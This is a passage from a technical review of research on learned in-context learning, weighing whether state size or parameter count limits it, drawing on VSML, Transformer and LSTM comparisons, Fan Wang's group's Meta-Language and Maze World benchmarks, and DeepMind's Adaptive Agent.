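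The version of VSML tested here has one layer linking 3,072 pixel values to ten classes. That makes 30,720 LSTMs with 32 numbers each, or about 983,000 numbers of state, calculated from the published settings. VSML therefore had the largest state of the three methods that learn without gradient descent. It also had the highest accuracy of the three on five of the six datasets and tied with the Transformer on the sixth.

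But VSML also has the advantage of symmetry. Every link follows the same rule, so the order of the pixels and labels makes no difference to the learning procedure. An experiment in Kirsch's thesis shows how much this can matter. He trained agents in a grid world to collect hearts, which gave a reward, and avoid traps, which gave a penalty. He then swapped the rewards. An ordinary recurrent network went on collecting the wrong item, while an agent with the VSML structure learned from experience which item now gave the reward. On the bandit tasks from Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the arms were already interchangeable in training, the two did about equally well. Symmetry, as well as state, could therefore have contributed to the high scores in the table.

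The first two rows also show that the result depends on how a learner uses its state as well as on the state's size. With gradient descent, the weights are the state. The one-layer network has about 30,730 weights, by calculation, and came within four points of the Transformer on MNIST. MAML differs from that network only in its starting weights, but scored almost 17 points lower.

### An LSTM and a Transformer with similar numbers of weights

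The LSTM in the table had 256 units. The paper's default Transformer had four layers, each with eight heads, and keys and values of 32 numbers. The state and parameter counts below are calculated from these settings, for images of 3,072 pixel values.

| | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| State after 100 examples | 512 numbers | 204,800 numbers |
| Parameters | about 3.4 million | about 4.0 million |
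| Accuracy on new MNIST tasks | 25.39% | 73.70% |

The LSTM carries two vectors of 256 numbers. It has about 3.4 million weights (4 × 256 × 3,338), which connect 3,072 pixel values, ten label values and its own 256 units to four sets of 256 units. The Transformer stores 2 × 32 × 8 × 4 = 2,048 key and value numbers for each example, or 204,800 after a hundred examples. It has about 3.1 million weights in its four layers and another 0.8 million in its input connections.

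The two networks have similar numbers of weights, but one has 400 times as much state. The weight counts are less comparable than they look, because about 3.2 million of the LSTM's weights only read in the image and just 262,144 connect its units to one another. In the Transformer the proportions are reversed, so it has far more weights for processing what it has read in.

An LSTM with as much state as this Transformer would need 102,400 units and about 42 billion recurrent weights. That comparison is impractical, so Kirsch and colleagues also tested designs that hold more state with fewer weights.

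### Four architectures at several state sizes

The experiment compared an ordinary LSTM, a Transformer, an "outer-product LSTM" and a version of VSML without its symmetries. It varied the settings that most affect each architecture's state size, trained each one on transformed images and measured its accuracy on new tasks.

The outer-product LSTM replaces the LSTM's main memory vector with a matrix. At each step, the network computes short vectors and multiplies them together to determine what to write to the matrix and what to erase. It reads the matrix with a query vector, much as linear attention does. With vectors of 16 numbers, the matrix has 256 entries, but the network has only 8 × 16² = 2,048 recurrent weights. An ordinary LSTM with a 256-entry memory vector has 4 × 256² = 262,144 recurrent weights, 128 times as many.

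The VSML version separates state from parameters even better. Kirsch and colleagues placed its LSTMs on a k × k grid, with k set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 24. To remove the symmetry between pixels and between labels, they added a learned set of weights before the grid and another after it. Each LSTM has 64 units and a state of 128 numbers, so the total state grows from 128 numbers at k = 1 to 73,728 at k = 24. The LSTMs all share their weights, so only the connections into and out of the grid add parameters as k increases. The state becomes 576 times as large, while the number of parameters rises by about a fifth, by a rough count.

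Accuracy rose with state size and correlated less well with parameter count. Models of all four architectures reached similar accuracy when their states were of similar size, even though their parameter counts were very different. The six grids would have performed about the same if accuracy had depended mainly on the number of parameters. Kirsch and colleagues concluded that a learned learning algorithm is limited by the state it can use for its next prediction, and that Transformers owe much of their success at learning to learn to the large state that attention gives them.

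This is good evidence that extra weights can't simply make up for missing state. It goes beyond the counting bound because it concerns what networks learn to do in practice. How far it supports the broader claim depends on several details.

### What else could explain the result

Kirsch and colleagues compare state size and parameter count using plots, and don't report a correlation coefficient for either. It is also unclear how to count a Transformer's state. Their formula (key size × layers × sequence length) gives 12,800 numbers for the default Transformer if the key size is 32. Counting the keys and values of all eight heads gives 204,800, 16 times as many. On a logarithmic scale, this difference wouldn't hide a strong trend, but it would shift the Transformer's curve sideways, so a curve that closely matched the others would no longer do so.

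Extra computation is a more serious alternative explanation. Every LSTM on the VSML grid runs at each step, so a grid with 576 times the state also does about 576 times the arithmetic. With roughly 20,000 shared weights and two updates per example, that is about 24 million multiplications per example instead of 40,000. The grids show that accuracy can rise with almost no new weights, but not whether the extra memory or the extra computation raised it.

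An ordinary LSTM uses each weight in one multiplication per step, so it does far more arithmetic than an outer-product LSTM with an equally large memory. If the two learn about equally well, as the plots suggest, the amount of arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. A direct test would let two models do the same processing but erase part of one model's memory before each prediction.

Training difficulty could also explain much of the LSTM's poor performance. Kirsch and colleagues used 256 units because larger LSTMs were harder to optimise. Results on the random tasks suggest that even this LSTM left most of its state unused. Storing ten arbitrary labels takes about 33 bits, and storing a 64-bit fingerprint for each of the ten images would take another 640. The LSTM's 512 numbers hold 16,384 bits at 32-bit precision, over 20 times the space it needed. It still reached only 58.72 per cent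 on a problem that the Transformer and VSML solved perfectly.

An LSTM also has to preserve information about the first example through 99 further updates, and the training signal has to travel back through all of them. A Transformer can look up the first example directly. Designs with more state may therefore learn better partly because they are easier to train to use that state. In that case, state size would still predict accuracy, but adding state to a design that is hard to train wouldn't necessarily improve its accuracy.

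Parameter count may matter in one of Kirsch and colleagues' own experiments. Narrow Transformers failed to learn new tasks however many tasks they trained on, and general learning appeared only above a certain width. A wider Transformer has more weights, but it can also store more about each example, and the experiment doesn't show which of these effects mattered. Each layer computes an example's keys and values from a vector whose length is the width, so at width 2, everything a layer stores about an example depends on just two numbers.

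The tasks were also small, with 100 examples and ten classes in all the main experiments. The models in the architecture comparison were tiny. The last mark on the scales of both plots is 2¹⁴, or 16,384, while the default Transformer has about 4 million parameters. When Kirsch and colleagues varied the sequence length between 50 and 400 examples, accuracy on the last image kept rising with length. But a longer sequence gives a Transformer more to learn from as well as more state.

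State size wasn't the main limit for photographs. When Kirsch and colleagues replaced the raw pixels with features from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 100 examples rose from 19.40 to about 45 per cent. The learner still had to store what it learned in its state, but it got more useful information from each example.

### Comparisons in other experiments

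Kirsch's thesis repeats the comparison of architectures without new experiments on state size, but extends the task generator to reinforcement learning. Kirsch recorded a standard algorithm as it learned to control a simulated four-legged robot, applied random projections to the observations and actions, and trained a Transformer to predict the actions of later, better versions of the controller. The Transformer could then learn, to some extent, to control other simulated machines, including a cart that balances a pole. It learned faster than the standard algorithm at first but levelled off at a much lower score. Kirsch expects more varied tasks, larger models and longer contexts to help, but leaves open how much each would contribute.

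Other researchers have compared recurrent networks with Transformers on different tasks, though not to isolate the effect of state size. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained networks on sequences of labelled images from 1,600 classes. They gave the recurrent networks the same depth, hidden layer size and number of parameters as the Transformer. The Transformer learned in context, but the plain recurrent networks and LSTMs did not, even after a thorough search for better training settings.

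We would expect this if state matters more than parameters, since a Transformer has far more state at the same parameter count. However, Chan and colleagues also found that the Transformer was better at in-weights learning, or storing fixed labels in the weights during training. A shortage of state for the current examples wouldn't obviously make the recurrent networks worse at that. They may just have been worse at the whole problem, or harder to train.

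The gap was smaller in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023). In linear regression, each example pairs a list of numbers with a weighted sum of them, and the learner must work out the weights. An LSTM learned to do this in context, but its errors were much larger than a Transformer's. They were about as large as those of a standard iterative method stopped after five rounds, long before it reaches the best solution. The researchers suspect that limited memory forces an LSTM to learn from each example as it arrives, while a Transformer can go back over all of them.

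Learning from each example as it arrives needn't be less accurate, though. The exact least-squares solution depends on the examples only through running totals of products. If each input is a list of 20 numbers, there are 230 totals, 210 for products of two input numbers and 20 for products of an input number and the output. An LSTM with 128 units carries 256 numbers, so it has room for them. If an LSTM of that size or larger is still less accurate than least squares, it probably hasn't learned the exact rule.

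The same researchers tried Transformers of different widths on lists of 20 numbers. Transformers with widths of 32 and 64 matched the least-squares solution, but narrower ones did not. As in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, changing the width changes both the number of weights and how much the Transformer can store about each example.

Two papers from 2025 found no advantage for the Transformer. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) compares a standard Transformer with three recurrent designs on problems about what would have happened under different conditions. Each recurrent network had three layers of 256 units. The LSTM, the gated recurrent unit and the Transformer didn't differ significantly in error. The simplest design, an Elman network without gates, did significantly worse once there were 17 or more examples. It carries 768 numbers from step to step, as many as the gated recurrent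 unit, so state size can't explain the difference between them.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) reports training a network of gated recurrent units and a Transformer on sequences from the same artificial source. Their errors were very similar at every position in the sequence and fell as more of the sequence became available. Both networks also showed signs of an abrupt improvement during training, which researchers had linked to an attention mechanism that the recurrent network doesn't have. If a few hundred numbers can summarise what matters in these tasks, as they could in the bandit tasks, a Transformer gains nothing from its larger state.

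## Small models with long contexts in Meta-Language and Maze World

Kirsch and colleagues tested small models on short sequences. Fan Wang's group, then at Baidu, compared larger Transformers on sequences of thousands of steps. *Benchmarking General-Purpose In-Context Learning* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) concluded that parameter count alone may not be crucial and recommended longer contexts and larger memories instead. The group's evidence for longer contexts is fairly good, but their evidence on parameter count is weaker, and they hardly tested memory size separately.

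Meta-Language and Maze World are benchmarks in which every task is new, so a model can't do well from stored knowledge and has to learn from its context.

### Learning an invented language

In the first benchmark, Meta-Language, each task is an invented language with 32 symbols. A neural network with random weights θ generates the text, and the probability of each symbol depends on the n symbols before it:

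p(xₜ | all earlier symbols) = f(xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₙ; θ)

The program draws new weights for every sequence, so each sequence is in a different language. It also rescales the generator's outputs to keep the language from being too regular or too random. The penalty for each prediction is again the cross-entropy. A predictor with the exact generator would have an average penalty between 0.5 and 1.0. Guessing uniformly among the 32 symbols gives a penalty of ln 32, about 3.5.

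The value of n sets the difficulty. There are 32ⁿ possible combinations of n symbols, or 1,024 for n = 2 and about a billion for n = 6. Each sequence has 4,096 symbols, enough to show each pair four times on average but only a tiny fraction of the six-symbol combinations, so when n is large the learner has to generalise from partial matches.

Fan Wang and colleagues trained models on 500,000 sequences, about 2 billion symbols, with n between 3 and 6, and tested them with n between 2 and 8. The largest model had 151 million parameters. Its predictions improved as the sequence went on at every level of difficulty, including n = 7 and n = 8, which were not in the training data, but they improved more slowly for larger n.

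They also tested the model on English text from PG-19, a collection of books. They assigned the 26 letters to symbols at random and used the remaining symbols for punctuation. The model had not been trained on any natural language, yet its predictions improved substantially as it processed more of the text. In a smaller demonstration, they gave the model lists of English words or simple sums, with mistakes in 15 per cent of the items. The model made fewer errors when continuing longer lists than shorter ones.

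### Three sizes of model

The researchers compared this model with two smaller ones. The state sizes below are calculated from the published settings by counting every key and value.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | State per symbol | State after 4,096 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 303 thousand | 6 | 64 | 768 numbers | 3.1 million numbers |
| 9.5 million | 12 | 256 | 6,144 numbers | 25.2 million numbers |
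| 151 million | 12 | 1,024 | 24,576 numbers | 100.7 million numbers |

On the simplest languages, with n below 4, the three models started at different levels of performance but were indistinguishable by the end of the sequence, even though the largest has 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. Extra parameters could not replace examples, since even the largest model did poorly at n = 2 until it had seen enough of the language.

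Fan Wang and colleagues concluded that about 10 million parameters were adequate for every n below 8. This implies that 303 thousand were not always adequate, so size mattered at the lower end of the range. The 9.5-million-parameter model is also twice as deep as the smallest model and has eight times the state, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

With n above 6, the models were still improving when the sequence ended. Fan Wang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the three sizes would reach the same level given a longer context. The largest model also learned slowly during training, and the team had to start it on easier languages (n = 2 and 3) before the main data. If it was still undertrained, the comparison underestimates the benefit of extra parameters.

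On the English text, the smallest model matched the other two by the end, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that all three learned only short, frequent patterns, such as common words. If so, this tie has a different cause from the one at n = 2, where the models had nearly reached the best possible score and extra capacity could not have helped. English has far more structure to learn, but training on random n-symbol languages may not have taught a model of any size how to find it.

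The experiment can't show whether a larger state helps, because none of the models was short of space. A symbol from a set of 32 takes five bits, so a complete record of the sequence takes 20,480 bits, or 640 numbers at 32-bit precision. The smallest model stores more than that for a single symbol. The recommendation to enlarge memory therefore rests mainly on earlier work, including the finding that state size predicts learning better than parameter count.

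### Finding the way through a maze

In the second benchmark, Maze World, an agent sees a random maze through a series of first-person images. Coloured beams of light mark several targets, which stay in place throughout the task. The agent receives repeated commands to walk to the target of a given colour. An agent that remembers the layout and where the targets are should reach them faster as the task goes on.

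Fan Wang and colleagues trained Transformers with 26 million and 237 million parameters to imitate a rule-based navigator and to predict the next image. The navigator has direct access to the maze's map, but only to the parts it has already seen. It explores until it knows where the target is, then takes a short route there. The training data were 120,000 episodes of 2,048 steps each. In these episodes, a much less reliable navigator moved through the maze, often at random, while the first navigator supplied the correct action for every step, which taught the models what to do after a mistake.

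The researchers also made two versions of the 26-million-parameter model with restricted attention. In one, every layer could use only the current step. In the other, each layer could also use the previous step, which gave the model an effective context of up to nine steps because each of its eight layers can pass information forward one step. All three versions have the same number of weights, so parameter count can't explain any difference between them. However, they differ in how much state they carry forward as well as in context length, because a model that looks back one step has almost nothing to carry.

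On recorded episodes, a longer context clearly improved the predictions, while the ninefold difference in parameter count had no visible effect. Image predictions improved mostly within the first 20 steps, probably because the next image depends mainly on the immediate surroundings. Predictions of the navigator's actions hardly improved between steps 10 and 500. The researchers think this is because the navigator's exploration is hard to imitate.

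The restricted models started as the full-context model and were trained further with the restriction in place. This gave them extra training, but their starting weights were suited to a long context, so it isn't obvious whether this favoured them or the full-context model.

The advantage of a long context was much less clear when the models had to walk through the mazes themselves. The full-context model collected more reward than random play or the one-step model, but it wasn't clearly better than the nine-step model.

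The rule-based navigator remembers its last three observations and copies them into long-term memory with a probability that the researchers can set. The full-context Transformer beat a navigator with this probability set to 5 per cent but did far worse than one set to 25 per cent. The two navigators differ only in how much they remember, so remembering more of the maze helps. The Transformer had the whole episode available but failed to make good use of it.

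Fan Wang and colleagues attribute this to imitation learning. Imitation worked better than reinforcement learning in Duan and colleagues' bandit experiments, but there the network received the same information as the algorithm it copied. In the maze, the navigator that the Transformer copies works from a map, which the Transformer has to infer from images. Poor exploration may also contribute, because a model that visits little of the maze has little to learn from, however long its context.

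The models also had to predict nine steps ahead. In mazes of 15 × 15 cells, the full-context model's predictions improved over the first 1,000 steps and then levelled off. In mazes of 25 × 25 cells or larger, no model did better beyond five steps ahead than the one-step model, whose predictions amounted to an average guess.

### What the parameters of a language model are for

Fan Wang and colleagues suspect that large language models use most of their parameters for zero-shot ability, meaning what a model can do without any examples, and relatively few for in-context learning. This would explain why a few million parameters could be enough to learn a new language from context, while large language models need billions. They compare this division to the small genome that specifies a much larger brain. They also propose a different way to build AI systems, in which meta-training on synthetic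 tasks teaches a model only how to learn, and real-world data then supplies the knowledge through its context.

This is partly plausible, because a general learning procedure can be compact, as Kirsch and Schmidhuber had shown with their network of tiny LSTMs. The Meta-Language results show the same for sequences of thousands of symbols, at least for languages in which each symbol depends on a few before it.

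But these experiments can't show how a language model uses its parameters. The benchmarks are designed to make stored knowledge useless, so extra parameters had little to store. The results give a rough idea of how many parameters are enough for one kind of learning, but other kinds may need more.

The two uses of parameters may also be hard to separate. Suppose a prompt contains three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word. The examples indicate the task, but the model can complete it only if its parameters already store the French for the fourth word. Those parameters are needed both for this in-context learning and for translation without examples.

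A better test would compare language models of different sizes on tasks where stored knowledge doesn't help, such as learning arbitrary labels. Results from full-scale language models suggest that size affects some in-context learning. Fan Wang and colleagues note that on existing language benchmarks, adding parameters to a model usually helps more than lengthening the context it learns from. They attribute this to the benchmarks, where stored knowledge can hide the effect of learning from context.

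### Later experiments in random worlds

The group's later work supports the emphasis on long contexts but leaves the claim about parameters largely untested, because its main comparisons vary the number of training tasks, sequence length and architecture, not parameter count.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (*OmniRL*, 2025) trained models on random decision problems like those of Duan and colleagues, but with up to 128 situations instead of ten. With 128 situations and five actions, an exact summary of how often each action led from one situation to another needs 128 × 5 × 128 = 81,920 counts. Some training sequences lasted about a million steps.

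The 128,000 training sequences came from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 different problems, with 16 situations in each. With 100 problems, the model adapted very quickly to familiar problems but couldn't learn new ones, which is task identification. With 1,000, it could learn new problems after about 10,000 training updates but lost the ability as training continued. With many more problems, it kept the ability but needed a longer context to adapt. One reason context length matters for a general learner is that recognising a familiar problem takes far fewer observations than working out a new one.

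Fan Wang and colleagues also compared gated slot attention, a relative of linear attention with a fixed-size state, to a Transformer that could look back only a limited distance. On problems with 64 situations, the Transformer did better during the first 2,000 steps, but gated slot attention was well ahead after 20,000. The difference was less obvious on problems with 16 situations. Learning took longer on problems with more situations, and the loss eventually stopped falling. The group couldn't tell whether the model had learned all there was to learn or had reached the limits of its architecture.

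The trained model could also learn some standard test problems, including crossing a slippery frozen lake, without changes to its weights. It did less well at swinging up a pendulum under normal gravity. *ICR-RL* (2025), which proposes a rival method, objects that this approach depends on massive training on decision problems and works only when situations and actions are discrete. For the pendulum, the researchers had to divide positions and speeds into 60 situations by hand.

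The clearest evidence about context comes from the group's return to mazes in *Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026). The group trained a model called L2World to predict the next image. They varied the number of training mazes and the training horizon, which is the length of a single task during meta-training, but kept the total number of images at 320 million. The table shows prediction accuracy in decibels, where a gain of three decibels roughly halves the squared error.

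| Training mazes | Training horizon (steps) | New mazes, after 1 step | New mazes, after 100 steps | New mazes, after 10,000 steps | Familiar mazes, after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100 | 18.01 | 19.00 | 19.63 | 21.77 |
| 128 | 10,000 | 17.54 | 20.96 | 21.52 | 26.00 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 18.45 | 19.63 | 20.31 | 20.48 |
| 32,000 | 10,000 | 16.37 | 23.17 | 24.65 | 25.05 |

With 32,000 mazes, the longer horizon improved the final predictions in new mazes by 4.3 decibels. The short-horizon model was already 3.5 decibels behind after 100 steps, a length both models were trained on, so testing it far beyond its training length does not fully explain the gap. The short-horizon model was ahead only at the very start, before there was much to learn from.

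L2World uses gated slot attention, so its state stayed the same size when the horizon grew. In the 2024 experiments, the Transformer's state grew with the context, so either the longer context or the larger state could have caused the improvement. L2World learned better with no extra state, because training on longer sequences taught it to use its state better.

The group also trained Dreamer, a system built around an LSTM, on the same 32,000 mazes with the long horizon. It reached 22.12 decibels in new mazes after 10,000 steps, compared with L2World's 24.65. A system that used only the previous four images reached 17.85. These systems also process images differently, so differences in memory may not explain the whole gap.

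Fan Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the error of a model that learns a new environment from a context of T steps. If there are |O| possible observations, |S| situations and |A| actions, then for a long enough context the error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√(2 |O| |S| |A| log(4|O|/δ)) / √T.

Halving this limit requires four times as much context. The formula contains no parameter count. But the proof assumes that training has already produced a model able to learn this way, so it can't show how many parameters such a model needs.

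In another test, shuffling some of the observations in the context hurt the model trained on 32,000 mazes more than the one trained on 128, which suggests that the 128-maze model relied more on mazes stored in its weights. The result supports the distinction between stored knowledge and in-context learning, but the test didn't measure how many parameters each uses.

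## Memory length and network size in DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind came closer than Fan Wang's group to testing memory size on its own. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), they varied the memory length, network size and number of training tasks of the Adaptive Agent (AdA), a reinforcement learning agent in a simulated 3D world. Increasing any of the three made AdA better at new tasks. The memory result is the most useful here because lengthening the memory did not change the number of parameters.

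### A world with hidden rules

AdA's world, XLand 2.0, contains coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids in landscapes with ramps, walls and plateaus. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and a set of "production rules" that turn some objects into others. For example, one rule replaces a yellow sphere and a black cube with new objects when the two come near each other. The system can generate at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks, and it can hide all or part of a rule from the agent.

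In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates it from the right pair of objects. Another destroys objects the player needs, so a wrong guess can ruin the attempt.

Each attempt, or trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds, which is 75 to 300 steps for the agent. The world then returns to its starting position, but the agent keeps its memory. AdA had one to six trials at each training task. Like the recurrent agents of 2016, it can improve from one trial to the next only by using what it remembers.

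Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks, with up to 13 trials at each. They scored only the last trial, as a fraction of the reward that AdA could earn after further training on the test tasks. The main single-player agent improved with extra trials on over 80 per cent of the tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its median score rose about as fast as that of human players. It typically tried combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently.

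The rules take up very little memory. By a rough count, with seven possible relations between objects, 12 kinds of object and at most three new objects per rule, there are about 1.9 million possible rules. Recording one takes about 21 bits, and five take about 105. But the agent also has to remember where things are, and to work out the rules from hundreds or thousands of first-person images before it can store them this compactly.

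### Three kinds of memory

Bauer and colleagues compared three memory designs. The first was a plain recurrent network of gated recurrent units, which carried forward only its current state. The second added attention to a recurrent network. It saved every eighth activation (the vector of numbers the network computed at that step) and kept 64 of them, covering 512 steps, all of which it could read directly.

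The third design, Transformer-XL, is a Transformer that stores a limited stretch of past activations in every layer. AdA's version had six layers and normally stored 300 steps in each. A stored activation already contains information from earlier steps, because the layer that produced it also attended to earlier steps. Information can therefore pass from layer to layer across up to 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps, which Bauer and colleagues call the effective memory length.

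All three agents had 76 million parameters in total and trained for 50 billion steps. The plain recurrent network failed to adapt. Transformer-XL did best, but adding attention to the recurrent network closed most of the gap.

Since the parameter counts matched, they can't explain the result. The amount of state may not explain most of it either. The recurrent network with attention had 64 stored activations and Transformer-XL had 1,800 across its six layers, yet the two performed fairly similarly. Direct access to old activations seems to have mattered more than their number. However, the researchers didn't match the designs on state, and they didn't try a plain recurrent network with a much larger state.

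The plain network may also have been harder to train, as Kirsch and colleagues' LSTM was. The position paper *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) argues that vanishing or exploding training signals limit a recurrent network's effective memory, whatever its size.

### Longer memory in the same network

The main scaling experiments changed one setting at a time. The table lists their designs. State is the number of values stored in Transformer-XL's memory, calculated from the published settings. The parameter counts cover only the Transformer. The rest of the agent, including the part that processes images, added 35 million to 268 million parameters.

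| Setting varied | Effective memory (steps) | Transformer parameters | Training tasks available | Training steps | State (numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory length | 600, 1,800, 3,000 or 4,200 | 23 million | 200 million | 25 billion | 0.35 to 2.4 million |
| Network size | 1,800 | seven sizes, 6 to 265 million | 25 billion | 75 billion | 0.52 to 3.5 million |
| Number of tasks | 1,800 | 23 or 75 million | 200 million or 25 billion | 25 billion | 1.0 or 1.8 million |

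Scores rose with memory length all the way to 4,200 steps. The gain was larger when AdA had more trials, as we would expect if the extra memory helped it learn from earlier attempts. It was also larger at the 20th percentile, the score an agent reaches or exceeds on 80 per cent of tasks. Longer memory therefore helped especially on the tasks where AdA scored lowest.

AdA's scores on five trials improved as its effective memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though five trials last at most 1,500 steps. This is probably because effective memory measures only how far back the model can reach in theory. At 1,800, each layer stores only 300 steps, the length of the longest trial, and anything older must be preserved as it passes through several layers. At 4,200, each layer stores 700 steps. Bauer and colleagues conclude that Transformer-XL uses activations it can access directly more easily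 than information it must recover from other activations.

This is good evidence that a learner can benefit from more memory without more parameters. But the experiment increased the amount of state, how far back the agent could look directly, and the computation per step at the same time, so it can't show which of these helped. A separate comparison controlled for total computation by giving agents with longer memories fewer training steps, and they still performed better.

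In another experiment, Bauer and colleagues extended the Transformer's effective memory from 1,800 to 7,200 steps without increasing the number of activations it stored. They put a small recurrent network in front of the Transformer to summarise recent steps, then let the Transformer attend to only one step in four. The longer memory didn't help on its own. Agents that had trained with at most six trials per task stopped improving after about 13 trials, and they had never learned to use anything older.

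Raising the maximum number of training trials from six to 24 made the biggest difference, even with the shorter memory. With more trials and a longer memory, AdA continued to improve over episodes lasting more than 30 minutes. Similarly, L2World's fixed-size state became more useful after training on longer sequences. In both cases, the training horizon limited how much the model could benefit from its memory.

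### Larger networks

Larger networks also scored higher, up to the largest one tested. As with memory, the gains were greater with more trials and on the hardest tasks. Scores rose with network size in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, although the networks were still improving when training ended.

We can't attribute these gains to parameters alone. Bauer and colleagues enlarged the networks by making them wider, and kept the number of layers at six so that the effective memory would not change. As in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, the extra width added state as well as parameters. From the smallest network to the largest, Transformer parameters rose 44-fold and the state rose almost sevenfold. The memory experiment also increased the state sevenfold, with no change in parameters. The two experiments used different numbers of tasks and training steps, so we can't compare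 them directly to determine how much of the benefit of width came from the larger state.

Larger networks compared less favorably when the researchers accounted for computation. With equal total computation, performance peaked at about 57 million Transformer parameters. But this comparison stopped the largest network after only 5 billion training steps, the first 4 billion of which included help from a teacher. The researchers also suspected that their hardware ran the larger networks inefficiently while the agent was playing. When they counted only the computation used to update the weights, larger networks still performed better, though by a smaller margin than when computation was ignored.

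### How size depends on the tasks

In the third experiment, a larger pool of training tasks helped both networks, and it helped the one with 75 million Transformer parameters more than the one with 23 million. Bauer and colleagues take this as a sign that larger networks are more likely to overfit when tasks are limited.

The 25 billion tasks combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, where a game is a goal with a set of rules. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games. AdA played each selected task for 30 episodes, so even if every episode had been one trial of the shortest length, 25 billion steps would have covered only about 11 million tasks, a small fraction of either pool. In the smaller pool, AdA would rarely have met the same task twice, but it would have met the same worlds and games many times in different combinations. The larger pool therefore probably helped by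 offering a greater variety of worlds and games, rather than more combinations of them.

An experiment in an empty room tested the effect of variety more directly. It kept the goals, objects and rules but removed the landscape, replacing the 4,000 worlds with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects. Performance began to fall once the Transformer had more than 42 million parameters, whereas with 4,000 different landscapes it was still rising at 75 million. The agents in the two settings had different teachers, so variety may not account for the whole difference.

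Larger networks improved even with the smaller pool of 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, not only when they had billions of tasks to choose from. How far the improvement continues seems to depend on how varied the tasks are. Bauer and colleagues varied memory length only with the smaller pool, so we don't know whether more varied tasks would have made long memory more valuable.

### The curriculum and the teacher

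Most randomly chosen XLand tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much, so Bauer and colleagues tested two ways of selecting tasks. The simpler one compares AdA on each task with a player that does nothing, and keeps the task only if AdA's results are varied and it isn't too easy for either player. The other, prioritised level replay, keeps a small archive of tasks on which AdA still makes large errors in predicting its rewards after several trials, so tasks that are hard only until the agent has explored them are less likely to get into the archive.

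Both curriculum methods did much better than random task selection, on the first trial as well as later ones. Prioritised level replay did better than the simpler method, especially with many trials. Both selected more complex tasks as the agent improved. The comparison didn't vary network size, so it doesn't show that larger networks depend on a curriculum more than smaller ones. The scaling experiments all used the simpler method, and the main agents used prioritised level replay.

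The evidence that large networks needed a teacher is much clearer. After training from scratch for 22 billion steps, a Transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million. When a trained 23-million-parameter teacher guided both for the first 4 billion steps, the larger network did clearly better. During those steps, each new agent chose its own actions, but training also pushed its choices towards those the teacher would have made in the same situation.

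A 23-million-parameter student outperformed an identical teacher, even when Bauer and colleagues counted the teacher's training as part of the student's, so the benefit of a teacher wasn't limited to helping a large network get started. They suspect that agents learn poor internal representations early in training and that a new network with a good teacher can avoid them. If they had trained every network from scratch, the extra parameters would have looked harmful. The architecture comparison used no teacher, so a teacher can't explain why the plain recurrent network failed.

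### Evidence from other agents

The AdA results come from one laboratory's agent in one kind of world, and most of the comparisons rest on a single training run per setting. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) gave other researchers a smaller, grid-world version of the tasks. It reports that a recurrent agent of the type introduced in 2016 remained well short of the best possible performance on its hardest set of tasks after a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA's main single-player agent had. This agrees with AdA's results for recurrent networks, but there was no matching Transformer for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the memory design caused the shortfall.

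Robot walking provides a better comparison. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a Transformer-XL to control about 100,000 simulated robots with randomly generated bodies, and let it keep its memory after a fall. They then tested it on models of ten real robots not used in training. A score of 1 means the robot reached its goal.

| Controller | A1 (four legs) | TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) | Average of ten robots |
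|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Transformer with 64 steps of context | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Gated recurrent units | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Transformer trained on that robot | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

At 50 steps per second, 64 steps last only 1.3 seconds. That was enough for the A1, a conventional four-legged robot, but almost useless for the TRON1, which is unstable and easily falls before the controller has adapted to its body. The long memory let LocoFormer learn from those falls. Unlike LocoFormer, the short-context Transformer also received a description of each robot's body. This should have helped, though it may have misled the controller about bodies unlike those in training. Liu and colleagues trained the recurrent controller under the same conditions as LocoFormer, but don't report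 a comparison at equal state.

Fan Wang and colleagues came closer to varying state alone in their random decision problems. Gated slot attention keeps its memory in a fixed number of slots, so removing slots shrinks the state but leaves nearly all the parameters in place. On problems with 128 situations, removing slots worsened predictions more than cutting the network from 18 layers to nine did. Removing layers also reduces both state and parameters, and the size of each effect must depend on how many slots or layers are removed. But the slot result shows that having too little state can worsen predictions even when the parameter count hardly changes.

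How the memory updates may also matter. *METTA* (2026) describes an agent with a neural memory that adapts during a task, and reports that it does much better than a 2016-style recurrent agent on unfamiliar robot-arm tasks. The paper attributes the gap to the recurrent agent's more passive and less expressive memory updates, a difference in design as much as in size.

The evidence on parameter count is weaker. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) compares models of 32, 70, 308 and 736 million parameters, all with a context of 2,048 steps. Performance improved up to 308 million and then seemed to level off, but hardware memory limits meant the largest model trained with a much smaller batch. The models were also tested in environments they had trained on, where a larger model may do better just by storing more skills in its weights.

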